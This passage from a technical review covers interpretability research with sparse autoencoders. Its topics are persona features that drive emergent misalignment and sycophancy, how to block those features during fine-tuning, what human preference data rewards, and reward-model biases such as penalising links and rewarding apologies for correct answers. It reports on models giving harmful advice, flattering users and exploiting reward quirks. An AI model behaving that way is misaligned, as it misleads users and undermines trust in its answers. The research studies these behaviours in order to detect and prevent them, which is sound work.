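Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried the method on two models. The first had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned, and they collected 35 pairs of its aligned and misaligned answers. The second sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, and they used 148 pairs for it. For each model, they steered with the 100 features that had the largest attribution difference and the 100 whose activity changed most compared with a separate, well-behaved model. In both cases, more of the features chosen by attribution could steer towards or away from the bad behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

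A feature labelled "provocative" topped the attribution lists for both misalignment and undesirable validation, and was also the strongest for steering towards each. Steering with it raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. (The 53% must be percentage points, because the model steered towards misalignment showed none beforehand.) The feature fires on long political arguments, promotes words such as "outrage" and "unacceptable", and makes the model write in a violent or incendiary style.

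This doesn't prove that misalignment and undesirable validation have a common cause. The feature may simply make answers more extreme, so that the model endorses a violent plan after one prompt and a user's mistaken belief after another. The attribution result is better evidence than the steering result because it comes from answers the model wrote without steering. But it is only an estimate, and removing the feature from both models would be a more direct test.

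### Steering away from sycophancy

Undesirable validation is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) looked for sycophancy features in Llama 3.1 8B using answers with several degrees of flattery. They started with a neutral answer to each prompt and had a model rewrite it three times to be more sycophantic, then three times in the other direction. They kept the features whose average activity never fell from one step to the next in either direction.

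They set sycophancy features to zero and left the reconstruction error in place. A grader then checked the answers to 50 prompts for three signs of sycophancy, and the score was the share found. The best of ten versions of the method scored 0.33, as low as the best anti-sycophancy system prompt, and the other nine scored between 0.37 and 0.48. Persona vectors, a steering method that doesn't use an SAE, scored 0.43, and features chosen by comparing only two kinds of answer scored 0.45 or 0.47. Because 0.33 was the best of ten results and scores varied widely between prompts (a reported spread of 0.27), the experiment shows that the features can reduce sycophancy, but not that they do so reliably better than the alternatives.

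An intervention can also lower a sycophancy score by making the model disagree more in general. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) compared a steering direction with the main directions of variation in sycophantic agreement and in factual agreement. The two sets of directions captured nearly equal shares of the steering direction, with a ratio of 0.94, so steering along it may also affect agreement with users who are right. Some of the prompts that Bohacek and colleagues used ask for opinions, for example on whether offensive speech is a major problem, and these can't rule out a general increase in disagreement.

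### Whether steering finds the natural cause

According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), steering finds a "control handle", which may not be the variable the model uses in its own computation.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this with function vectors, which are averages of attention-head outputs, not SAE features. They gave a Qwen model and a Llama model prompts with worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, and shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer made sense. They then compared adding a function vector at one layer with copying in the activations from the unshuffled prompt at that layer and every later one. Adding the vector recovered 54% of the effect of copying in Qwen and 82% in Llama.

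But the function vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between activations on the correct and shuffled prompts, so they did not recreate the state that the model normally reaches. When the team shortened them to that length, the vectors recovered less than 2%. Copying the natural activation at that one layer also had almost no effect, so the model's own information about the task may be spread over several layers or tokens.

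Similarly, *MoRFI* (2026) reports steering SAE features that fine-tuning had shifted, to undo the shift and recover the model's accuracy. The best results came from overshooting, with some features pushed far below their original levels and others far above. This improved the model but left it in a state unlike either the original or the fine-tuned model's.

Wang and colleagues didn't rule this out for the toxic persona feature, because they chose the steering strength based on how coherent the answers were, not on how much fine-tuning had raised the feature. *Many Are My Names* ties the strength to the feature's peak activity, which is closer to natural use, but acknowledges that steering at this strength also takes the model outside its normal range. A more direct test would raise the feature in the original model by exactly as much as fine-tuning did.

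A small experiment by Shih and colleagues provides stronger and more specific evidence than anyone has yet shown for a persona feature. They trained a model to track a hidden state through a series of moves, then edited its internal record of the state and left the text unchanged. If the model used that record, it should apply the next move to the edited state. It did so in 80% of cases on one version of the task and 91% on another, compared with about 2% for edits in random directions. When they changed the next move, the answer changed to match.

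### Persona features in open-weight models

Ablation is a better test than steering of whether a feature naturally causes a behaviour, because it removes only activation that is already there. In *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen (2025) ablated features in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning both on bad medical advice. Their SAEs had about 131,000 features and were trained on the chat models rather than the base models. They found features for evil personas, sarcasm and manipulation, much like those in GPT-4o. Setting ten of them to zero at one layer substantially reduced misalignment in each model and kept the answers coherent, but some misalignment remained. The ten features also became more active in models trained on good medical advice, though less so, which means that increased activation alone isn't a sign of misalignment.

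Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* by comparing models trained on bad advice with models trained on good advice in the same field. From the features that differed most, they picked about 30 per model whose descriptions seemed relevant and used them to steer the well-behaved models. The table gives misalignment rates in per cent, with incoherence held to 10% for steering.

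| Model | Features tested | Features that caused misalignment | Best rate from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1 | 35.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6 | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3 | 26.7 |

In the three smaller models, steering with features chosen by their descriptions produced average misalignment rates of 2.2% to 4.6%, while random features from the same pool produced 0.2% or less. But a feature's rank by change in activity did not correlate with its steering effect, which supports choosing features by attribution.

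In Qwen and Gemma 2, suppressing the feature that caused the most misalignment did not consistently restore good behaviour in the misaligned models. Fine-tuning had apparently produced their misalignment in some other way. Other features could both cause and reduce misalignment. Strengthening assistant features was often effective at reducing it, as in GPT-4o. In Llama, strengthening a feature that fires when the assistant states its role cut misalignment after bad medical training from 22.9% to 1.7%.

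### Blocking features during fine-tuning

If a persona feature causes the misalignment that fine-tuning produces, keeping the feature from rising should prevent the misalignment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B in *BLOCK-EM*. They compared the original model with one trained on bad financial advice, then selected 20 features that could cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one.

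Next, they fine-tuned the original model again with an extra penalty. Let z_k be the coefficient of feature k in the model during training and z_k,base its coefficient in a frozen copy of the original. Let K⁺ be the selected features that had risen in the misaligned model and K⁻ those that had fallen. The penalty, averaged over the tokens of the training answers, is

L_block = Σ ReLU(z_k − z_k,base)² over K⁺ + Σ ReLU(z_k,base − z_k)² over K⁻,

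and training minimises the usual loss plus λ L_block. If a feature in K⁺ has a coefficient of 1.0 in the original and 1.5 in the new model, it adds 0.25 to the penalty. If it drops to 0.6 it adds nothing, because the penalty applies only to changes in the harmful direction.

Without the penalty, 40% of answers on a separate set of prompts were misaligned. With λ at 1,000, the rate fell to 21% and the answers stayed coherent. With λ at 100,000, it fell to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. The same 20 features also worked for other kinds of bad training data. Across six fields, one setting reduced misalignment by an average of 93%, increased incoherence by 2.7 percentage points, and lowered performance on the narrow task by 4%. That task was to give bad advice, so the models had still learned the behaviour in their training data.

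This is better evidence of a natural cause than steering provides, because the penalty keeps features near their original levels instead of pushing them to unusual ones. The choice of features also mattered, since penalising random features, or those whose activity changed most, reduced misalignment only partly or not at all.

Blocking the first 20 features reduced misalignment in a short training run, but the misalignment came back with more training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that this happened even when they froze all the layers after the one with the penalty. Replacing that layer's activations with the original model's, token by token, eliminated the misalignment again, so the harmful signal was still passing through that layer, probably in other features. A new search found more features there that could steer misalignment, and blocking both sets kept the rate lower.

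Two studies that block directions found without an SAE show how much the method matters. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had Qwen2.5-14B read the same answers after instructions describing the speaker as reckless or cautious, and took the main directions in which its activations differed. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. But the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment can't show that these directions carry only the broad effect. *BLOCK-EM* comes closer to showing this for its features.

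Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, studied a persona direction in other Qwen2.5 models. Removing it from a misaligned model cut misalignment from 21% to 10%, but, more surprisingly, steering away from it during training on bad medical advice raised misalignment from about 24% to 50%. The increase occurred with three training seeds, but not when steering in random directions. One possible explanation is that training compensated for the steering, and the compensation remained afterwards.

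The persona direction's role also depended on the training method. After fine-tuning on insecure code with only low-rank weight changes, the 32B model gave 3.4% misaligned answers and its activations moved towards the persona direction. After full fine-tuning on the same data, it gave 0.3% misaligned answers and its activations moved away from that direction. A claim that a persona feature causes emergent misalignment should therefore specify the training data and method.

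### Tracing features to training data

Persona features exist before the harmful fine-tuning, so the model presumably learned them from its original training text. To find the kind of text responsible, Vetter and colleagues ran one million web documents through the models and ranked them by the average activity of each of 23 features that could cause misalignment. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of abuse and coercive control, and political opinion pieces. Features for sarcasm fired on mocking documents about many subjects.

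To check the ranking, they fine-tuned each model on the 1,000 documents that most activated one of its features. The feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases, but this was not enough to cause emergent misalignment. For three of the features, they also turned suitable documents into prompt-answer pairs, cleaning up the human-written text but keeping its content and tone. Fine-tuning on these pairs produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and in that case 32% of answers were incoherent.

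Text written by a language model had a stronger effect. When GPT-4o-mini used the same documents only as inspiration for new prompts and answers, fine-tuning on these pairs produced up to 10.8% misalignment with few incoherent answers. Pairs inspired by random documents produced less misalignment, for example 4.0% rather than 10.4% in Gemma 3. The subject matter therefore contributes, but so does the form of a direct answer to a prompt or something about model-written prose, whose effects can't be separated in this experiment.

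Villain stories activate these features, but that does not prove that the stories created them. A document can activate a feature without having helped to form it, and Vetter and colleagues used a similar collection of web text because the models' real training data is not public. Testing whether the stories created the features would require training a model without them, which the team did not have the resources to do.

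## Preferences recorded in human feedback

Preference pairs are another part of the training data that shapes a model's behaviour. Developers usually have these pairs, so they can search them directly for differences between the answers raters chose and those they rejected. An SAE can help by suggesting differences that nobody thought to look for.

### Measurable and expressed preferences

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes measurable from expressed preferences. Measurable preferences are the ways the two answers in a pair differ, and expressed preferences are the differences that also predict the label. Suppose developers want to know whether people prefer secular or traditional advice. If the two answers to each prompt are either both secular or both traditional, the dataset can't measure this preference. Collecting more labels won't help, because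 the raters never choose between the two.

The way developers generate answers limits what they can learn from raters. The datasets PRISM and Community Alignment both contain conversations that people started about their values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers per prompt, with instructions to express diverse values. Those answers are similar in style but differ more in content, such as whether they discuss social justice or the environment. Developers can check how answers differ before they pay anyone to label them.

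### From text embeddings to features

Movva and colleagues use an embedding model to turn each answer in a pair into a text embedding, a vector that represents the meaning of the whole text. They subtract one vector from the other and train an SAE on the differences, with a new SAE for each dataset. The SAE doesn't use the internals of a reward model or of the model that wrote the answers.

Each SAE has only 32 features, with about four active per pair of answers. A positive coefficient means that answer A shows more of the feature, a negative one means that answer B does, and zero means that the feature doesn't distinguish them. The SAEs are small because two answers to the same prompt tend to differ in few ways. With 128 features, a larger share were redundant or hard to describe, and predictions of the labels didn't improve. But the larger SAE for Community Alignment had 72 distinct features,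 compared with 24 in the small one, so the small one misses some specific differences.

As with other SAEs, a language model describes each feature from examples, in this case five pairs of answers. A second model then judges which answer in each of 300 other pairs better fits the description. The description's fidelity is the correlation between these judgements and the feature's coefficients. The team generates five descriptions per feature, keeps the best, and drops the feature if the correlation isn't statistically significant. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed, compared with about five when the team used principal components instead of an SAE. The average fidelity was only 0.33, so a description is a starting point for reading the pairs themselves.

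The last step is a logistic regression for each feature:

Pr(A preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ),

where z is the feature's coefficient and ℓ is the difference in word count, both rescaled to have a standard deviation of one. If β is 0.5, raising z by one standard deviation multiplies the odds that A wins by e^0.5, or about 1.65. Including ℓ keeps a feature from getting credit just because it is more common in longer answers. The regression doesn't control for anything else.

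### What the labels favour

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers because embeddings are unlikely to show which answer is correct. On the five datasets they analysed most closely, the features predicted the labels with an average AUROC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model fine-tuned on the same data. They report that the features achieve 67% of the reward model's gain over chance.

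The share varied widely around that average. It was 93% for LMArena, a site where users vote between two chatbots' answers, but only 30% for HH-RLHF, a dataset of judgements about helpful and harmless assistants. A list of features is therefore a good summary of what predicts LMArena votes but a poor summary of what predicts HH-RLHF judgements. The features may not capture whether an answer suits its prompt, since the embeddings cover only the answers. For HH-RLHF, adding information about how the answer relates to the prompt improved predictions from the full embeddings.

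Some Community Alignment raters explained their choices in writing, and these explanations were not given to the SAE. A language model judged that 60.4% of them matched at least one of the answer pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. Its instructions were to count a match if the explanation mentioned the feature's subject, even if the rater's opinion was the opposite of the predicted one. This is good evidence that the features capture things raters notice, but it doesn't show whether each feature influenced the choice in the predicted direction.

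The table lists some of the largest or most informative effects. Each number is the average percentage-point change in an answer's predicted chance of winning when it has the feature, with length held constant.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
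| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 |
| HH-RLHF | Has a neutral tone without profanity | +14 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

The LMArena refusal feature is strongest on pairs where one model correctly refuses a toxic request and the other complies. LMArena voters almost always chose the answer that complied, while raters for HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF tended to choose the refusal. A developer who mixes these datasets therefore trains on contradictory labels.

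Separate SAEs have different features, so the team used a language model to look for the same features in 10,000 pairs from each dataset. Reddit users favoured jokes and informality, while HH-RLHF raters disfavoured them. The two groups may still have similar tastes, because the Reddit labels come from upvotes on forum comments, and someone who enjoys a joke on a forum may not want one from an assistant.

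Community Alignment's raters probably rejected answers that promoted sustainability because they were off topic. In one pair, a user wanted elegant outfits for a formal event, and the rejected answer advised renting or buying second-hand for the sake of the environment. Hostility to environmentalism is a less likely explanation, because 75% of the raters describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to penalise mentions of sustainability everywhere, including in answers to people who ask about it.

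*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a way to check whether raters disfavour a feature only where it is out of place or across the whole dataset. The method groups the data by topic, measures each feature's effect within each group, and keeps only effects that have the same sign in two separate halves of the data.

### Relabelling and personalisation

Movva and colleagues used the refusal feature to repair the LMArena data. They took up to 1,000 pairs on which the feature was strongest, swapped the chosen and rejected answers, and trained a reward model on the result. On the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, the model trained on the original labels scored 8.9%. Guessing would score 25%, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. With 1,000 labels flipped, the score rose to 46.2%. Scores on the other parts of the test, such as mathematics and following instructions,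 did not clearly change.

This experiment supports a causal claim about how labels affect a reward model, because the team changed the labels and observed the result. It doesn't explain why people voted as they did. It also doesn't show that the SAE was needed, since a language model asked to find refusals of toxic requests might have picked out much the same pairs. The changed labels record what the researchers think a safe model should do, not what the voters wanted. A developer can reasonably make that change, but the new labels shouldn't be described as human feedback.

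LMArena votes also determine a public ranking of chatbots. Flipping the same labels moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 Elo points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112. Before the flip, a model's rank depended noticeably on how willing it was to answer toxic requests.

In the personalisation experiment, the team kept the labels and let each feature's effect differ between raters. They assumed that each rater's β for a feature comes from a normal distribution with mean β_j and standard deviation τ_j, so a large τ_j means that raters disagree. In Community Alignment, raters disagreed most about prose versus lists, with a τ of 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next largest. The mean was −0.37, so most raters favoured lists, but an estimated 18% preferred prose.

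The team then fitted one general model on the raters with the fewest labels. For each of the other raters, they adjusted only the weight on prose versus lists, using up to 16 of that person's conversations. This improved AUROC for predicting the person's remaining choices by 1.1%. A reward model personalised without this restriction might improve more, but it could also learn to repeat a user's political views back to them. Adjusting only a formatting feature avoids that risk but brings only a small benefit.

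### From correlation to cause

Movva and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure their features cause raters' preferences. An answer with headings may also be better organised or more complete, and the regression controls only for length. A stronger test is to rewrite an answer so that only one attribute changes, then have people choose between the two versions.

Rewriting a text to change one attribute usually changes others too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) address this in *RATE*, a method for testing reward models. In one experiment, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite the reviews to begin with a consonant. One review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, but GPT-4o had also corrected the typos, so the rise could not be attributed to the consonant alone. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the reward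 stayed at −5.6. RATE compares the two rewritten versions, both free of typos, and so correctly finds no effect of the vowel.

The method of rewriting twice works only if the side effects are similar in both directions. When Reber and colleagues applied it to leading reward models, length had a much smaller effect than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggested. Much of the apparent preference for long answers came from other properties they tend to have.

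In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested people's preferences for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They used 100 rewritten response pairs for each attribute and collected three human judgements per pair. Across the five attributes, the amount of the attribute had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's.

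In 2,500 pairs from the data used to train the tested reward models, raters chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. The correlation between lists and human choices was higher in the controlled rewrites than in this training data, while the correlation for jargon was lower. This suggests that people do like lists, but that the apparent taste for jargon came at least partly from something else about those answers. However, different people judged the two sets, and an attribute may be more noticeable when little else differs.

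As in the earlier example of bulleted lists, a reward model can learn to favour jargon because it predicts the labels, even if it doesn't cause people's choices. If the answer with jargon wins 54.4% of the time, a reward model that can detect only jargon minimises its loss by scoring that answer higher by ln(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18. This reduces the average Bradley–Terry loss only from 0.693 to 0.689. But when two answers are otherwise equal, a lead of 0.18 makes the model prefer the one with jargon every time, even though people preferred it only 54.4% of the time. This may partly explain why the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs.

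Rewriting answers also shows how often plausible explanations are wrong. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models explain why a reward model scored one answer above another. They then added the supposed cause to the lower-scored answer, which should raise its score, and removed it from the higher-scored answer, which should lower that score. For one reward model, only 36% of GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests. Explanations from smaller models trained on the results of such tests passed 44% to 48% of the time. A reward model can score thousands of rewrites with little effort, but testing all the features from a preference dataset on people would require new human judgements for each one.

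### What reward models memorise

A reward model can also fit a label by memorising the pair, without learning anything that applies to other pairs. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this on PRISM and Community Alignment. For each dataset, they trained 25 reward models on different subsets, leaving each pair out of five of the subsets. A pair's memorisation score is the average probability of the correct label under models trained on the pair, minus the average under models trained without it. A pair that the models get right either way scores close to zero.

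Memorisation was high for pairs where the user liked one answer much more than the other. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a waste, because a good reward model should handle clear cases with general rules and memorise only the difficult ones. The reward models also learned artefacts of how researchers built the datasets. In PRISM, the most important was which language model wrote each answer. In Community Alignment, one was whether the user was recruited in a second round.

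In the third pattern, the reward models applied simple rules too widely. On new pairs, they tended to favour the longer answer and the one that complied with the request. They therefore had to memorise many of the pairs in which the preferred answer was a refusal or the shorter one.

Verhoeven and colleagues reused the SAE method to describe these pairs without choosing the features in advance, again with 32 features and about four active per pair. They took the embeddings from the language model they had used as the starting point for their reward models. In PRISM, the pairs that the reward models predicted well even without training on them had long, neutral, compliant winning answers. The most heavily memorised pairs had brief winning answers, sometimes a single word. This fits the earlier analysis of PRISM, in which answering only "yes" lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 32 points.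 In Community Alignment, the features hardly separated the memorised pairs from the rest.

To make memorisation easier to study, the team trained the reward models for three times as long as was best for accuracy on new pairs, so reward models in ordinary use probably memorise less. The SAE's training also included a penalty for failing to predict how well the reward models had learned each pair, which encouraged it to find features that separate the groups. Verhoeven and colleagues describe their results as associations. They write that establishing causes would require editing the reward model's internal representations, which SAEs trained on its own activations make possible.

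## Features that raise or lower a reward model's score

A reward model is in some ways easier to explain than a language model. Its output is one number, so researchers don't have to choose a metric, and every preference pair provides two answers to compare. If the SAE is applied to the reward model's last layer, they can also calculate each feature's share of a score with simple arithmetic.

### Splitting a score into features

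A reward model typically computes its score from the activation h at the answer's last token, after the last layer. The output layer, or reward head, consists of a list of weights w and a constant c:

r = w · h + c

If an SAE reads the same activation, h is the sum of the SAE's offset b, the active features' contributions zᵢdᵢ and the reconstruction error ε. Putting this sum in place of h gives

r = Σ zᵢ(w · dᵢ) + w · ε + (w · b + c).

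The dot product w · dᵢ is the reward that feature i adds per unit of its coefficient. The last bracket is the same for every answer.

In the two-dimensional example from the first section, the activation was (2.7, 0.7). Let w be (1, −1), and let b and c be zero.

| Part of the activation | Vector | Contribution to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| First feature | 2 × (1, 0) | 2.0 |
| Second feature | 1 × (0.6, 0.8) | −0.2 |
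| Reconstruction error | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.2 |
| Total | (2.7, 0.7) | 2.0 |

The squared length of this SAE's error is only 0.3% of the activation's, which is excellent by the usual measure. Yet the error contributes a tenth of the reward, enough to cancel the second feature's contribution. SAE training keeps the error small but doesn't stop it from pointing along w, so an explanation of a score should include how much of it comes from w · ε.

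To explain a preference, a researcher subtracts one answer's decomposition from the other's. Suppose the answer above competes with one that has coefficients of 2 and 3 and no error, so that its reward is 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. The second feature accounts for 0.4 of the 0.6 gap in reward, and the error accounts for 0.2. The first feature contributes nothing to the gap, although it is by far the largest part of both scores.

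*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) provides a software library that implements this decomposition. It computes w · dᵢ for every feature directly from the weights, so a researcher can rank all of an SAE's features without running the reward model again. The ranking shows only how much a feature would add per unit of activation, so a feature can rank high but add nothing because it never fires. The library's formula also leaves out the error term, though Nadaf acknowledges that the features don't account for all of the reward. Nadaf had not yet run the SAE decomposition on a real reward model and lists this as the next experiment, which would show whether a few features account for most of the reward.

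Most language models also rescale the final activation before the output layer, for example by dividing it by its root mean square. Nadaf treats this step as part of w. This works for describing a score, because every contribution is divided by the same number. It can mislead about ablation, because removing a feature also changes that number. In the example, the root mean square is 1.97, so the reward becomes 1.01, and the decomposition predicts that removing the second feature would raise it by 0.10. The actual rise is 0.47, because removing the feature also lowers the root mean square. With thousands of dimensions and dozens of active features, removing a single feature usually changes the root mean square much less than this.

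Some reward models have no single reward direction w. ArmoRM, for example, scores each answer on 19 objectives and weights them differently for each prompt. Nadaf's library uses the average of the 19 directions as an approximation.

### Why earlier layers need an experiment

At an earlier layer, w · dᵢ measures only how much the feature would add to the reward if its contribution passed unchanged through the residual stream to the head. Most of the feature's effect may instead depend on later attention and MLP layers. For example, a feature that detects an insult in the middle of an answer can affect the score only if attention carries the information to the last token, where a later MLP may turn it into a vector along w. Such a feature could lower the reward a great deal even if w · dᵢ = 0.

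Attribution replaces w with the gradient g of the reward, so feature i's estimated contribution at one token is zᵢ(g · dᵢ). At the last layer, g equals w apart from the rescaling, and the estimate is exact. At earlier layers, researchers have to check the estimate by ablation.

Nadaf's experiments suggest that the direct route matters little until the late layers. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight reward model, the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, measured along w, first reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the model. Before that point, a feature's alignment with w is probably a poor guide to its role in the preference.

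Nadaf also compared direct contributions with causal effects, using whole attention and MLP blocks instead of SAE features. A block's direct contribution is the dot product of its output with w. (Nadaf calls this attribution, but it doesn't involve gradients.) To measure causal effects, Nadaf took one preference pair from each of three categories and replaced each of the 64 blocks' outputs on the preferred answer with that block's output on the rejected one. Direct contributions didn't predict the effects on these pairs. The average correlation between the two rankings of the blocks was −0.26 in Skywork and −0.03 in ArmoRM. On the helpfulness pair in Skywork, the last MLP had the largest direct contribution, 5.60, while the first MLP had the largest effect, 30.31.

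Nadaf suggests that other routes make up for a late MLP, but this can't explain the near-zero effect reported for the last MLP, because no block comes after it. Replacing its output at the last token should change w · h by exactly the difference in direct contributions. A more likely explanation is that the library lines up the two answers by position. When the rejected answer is shorter, the preferred answer's last token keeps its original activation, and the head reads only that token. The same alignment could explain the first MLP's huge effect, since the replacement puts information about the wrong words into the answer. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how much direct contributions and causal effects differ, although there are good theoretical reasons to expect a difference.

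### Ablating features in a preference model

The first attempts to interpret reward models with SAEs used small models. In *Early Experiments in Reward Model Interpretation*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues studied what two Pythia models, the larger with 410 million parameters, had learned from training on human feedback. Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) went further in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, causally testing features in a 7-billion-parameter preference model (another name for a reward model) trained on HH-RLHF.

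The researchers trained SAEs on six layers, with about 32,000 features in each, and took the 2,000 preference pairs with the largest gap between the two rewards. They used attribution, with four steps of integrated gradients, to pick the 300 features in each SAE with the largest estimated effects. They then ablated these one at a time and measured the actual change in reward, which took about a hundredth of the compute needed to ablate all 32,000. Finally, they wrote short answers with and without the suspected attribute to check that the reward changed as expected from the feature's description.

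One feature fired on "I don't know". In one pair, ablating it raised the chosen answer's reward from 4.79 to 6.02 and left the rejected answer's unchanged, because the feature was inactive there. The feature had therefore lowered the reward of the human-preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In a prompt that Riggs and Brinkmann wrote, "I don't know" scored −7.19, lower than a true but unrelated statement that Paris is the capital of France.

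Other features lowered the reward for repeated text. Averaged over five questions and four paraphrases, the effect of ablation was largest on exact repeats, small on paraphrases and absent on unrelated answers. This pattern is better evidence than a single example because it shows that the effect depends on repetition and not merely on ablation.

Some features raised the reward for unnecessary politeness. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about France's capital increased its score. The team found four features involved, including one for the thanks and one for the punctuation after it. Answers in which the assistant admitted an error and told the user they were right also scored much higher. Ablating three features reduced this increase, and the effect also appeared with questions about Mark Twain, the largest mammal and the number of planets. A policy model that optimised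 this score could learn to apologise for correct answers.

Ablating the features rarely removed the whole difference in reward. Ablating the four thank-you features brought the score back to that of the plain answer for "The capital of France is Paris", but not for "France's capital is Paris". Ablating the features for admitted errors, repetition and links also left some of the difference. This is partly because several features can respond to the same attribute. For repetition, a second feature fired on the punctuation after the repeated text, and ablating both features removed more of the difference than ablating one. The written answers also differed in more than the intended attribute. In the "I don't know" test, some of the difference came from whether the answer ended with a full stop.

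A few features described as responding to film titles and famous names seemed to affect the reward, but when Riggs wrote answers to test them, the reward didn't change as expected. Riggs suspected that they responded to items in a list instead. Ablating a feature can therefore change the reward even when the feature's description is wrong.

The exact decomposition needs an SAE on the last layer, but Riggs and Brinkmann found that their SAEs for later layers reconstructed activations less accurately and had less interpretable features. They suggest that late activations in a reward model may not be sparse sums of features. Zhang and colleagues avoid this trade-off by building a reward model whose head takes SAE features as input, which makes the decomposition exact.

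### Where the penalty for links came from

Some of the strongest negative features fired on links. Separate features fired on "https", the slashes and ".com", and many had similar directions. An answer with a made-up link scored lower than an unrelated fact about Paris, and ablating the top five link features didn't eliminate the difference.

In a comment on the post, the user nostalgebraist traced the penalty to the training data. Among HH-RLHF pairs in which only one answer contained "https://", that answer was rejected 940 times and preferred 199 times. For "I don't know", the counts were 230 rejected and 165 preferred.

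These counts give a rough idea of how large the penalties should be. If a reward model had no other information about two answers, the Bradley–Terry loss would be lowest with a penalty of ln(940/199), about 1.55, for a link and ln(230/165), about 0.33, for "I don't know". Ablating the "I don't know" feature changed the reward by 1.2 in the example above, much more than 0.33. But that example was among those where ablation had the largest effect, so the feature's average effect may be closer to 0.33.

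Raters may have rejected answers with links because language models often invent web addresses, so the counts don't show that raters dislike links. The reward model could have learned from these rejections to penalise links in general.

Nostalgebraist also asked what happens in the 199 pairs where the penalty points the wrong way. The reward model may get these pairs wrong, other features may outweigh the link features, or the link features may stay inactive. Ablating the link features on those pairs would help distinguish these possibilities, but nobody reports having done it. The short invented answers may also exaggerate the problem. Riggs agreed that "Thank you. No problem!" had probably never appeared as an assistant's answer in the training data, so the bonus for it may be an accident of unfamiliar text rather than a rule the model applied to ordinary answers.

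Another commenter found the features superficial and wondered whether preference learning is really so crude. Riggs blamed the weak preference model and expected better ones not to have the same problems. A newer model still penalises links, though not on every kind of prompt. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) tested Skywork-V2-8B, which led a standard ranking of reward models at the time. Language models rewrote answers with and without a link. On 512 varied prompts, a link lowered the reward by 0.84 on average, while on requests for how-to guides the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The language models chose which links to add, so some may have been useless, and a low score for those would be reasonable.

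One commenter asked whether Riggs and Brinkmann could have found the same things without an SAE, by reading high-scoring and low-scoring answers, guessing what raised the score and editing answers to check. The commenter argued that developers already work this way, and that this is how they learned that reward models give long answers higher scores. Riggs replied that features help to isolate an effect. Someone who shortens an answer to test the effect of length may also remove a full stop, and a list of the features that changed would show this. Riggs conceded that the method as it stood was unlikely to find all the important features in a large dataset.

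The reply is plausible, but Riggs and Brinkmann didn't compare the two approaches. A careful reader could also have guessed most of their findings, such as a penalty for repetition. Wang and colleagues later automated the reading of scored answers, and report that their first attempts to find undesirable features with SAEs were less successful.

### Features that separate chosen from rejected answers

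Riggs and Brinkmann looked for features that change the score. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, instead used the preference labels to look for features related to safety. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs, many of them about harmful requests. They then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on activations three quarters of the way through each model, first on general text and then on the last token of each sentence in the preference data.

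They gave each feature a contrast score,

sᵢ = (Aᵢ⁺ − Aᵢ⁻) / (Aᵢ⁺ + Aᵢ⁻ + C),

where Aᵢ⁺ is the feature's total activity on the chosen answers, Aᵢ⁻ its total on the rejected ones, and C the average of Aᵢ⁺ + Aᵢ⁻ over all features. The constant keeps rare features from getting extreme scores. If C is 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 200/500 = 0.4. One with totals of 3 and 0 scores 3/103, or about 0.03, although without C it would score 1.

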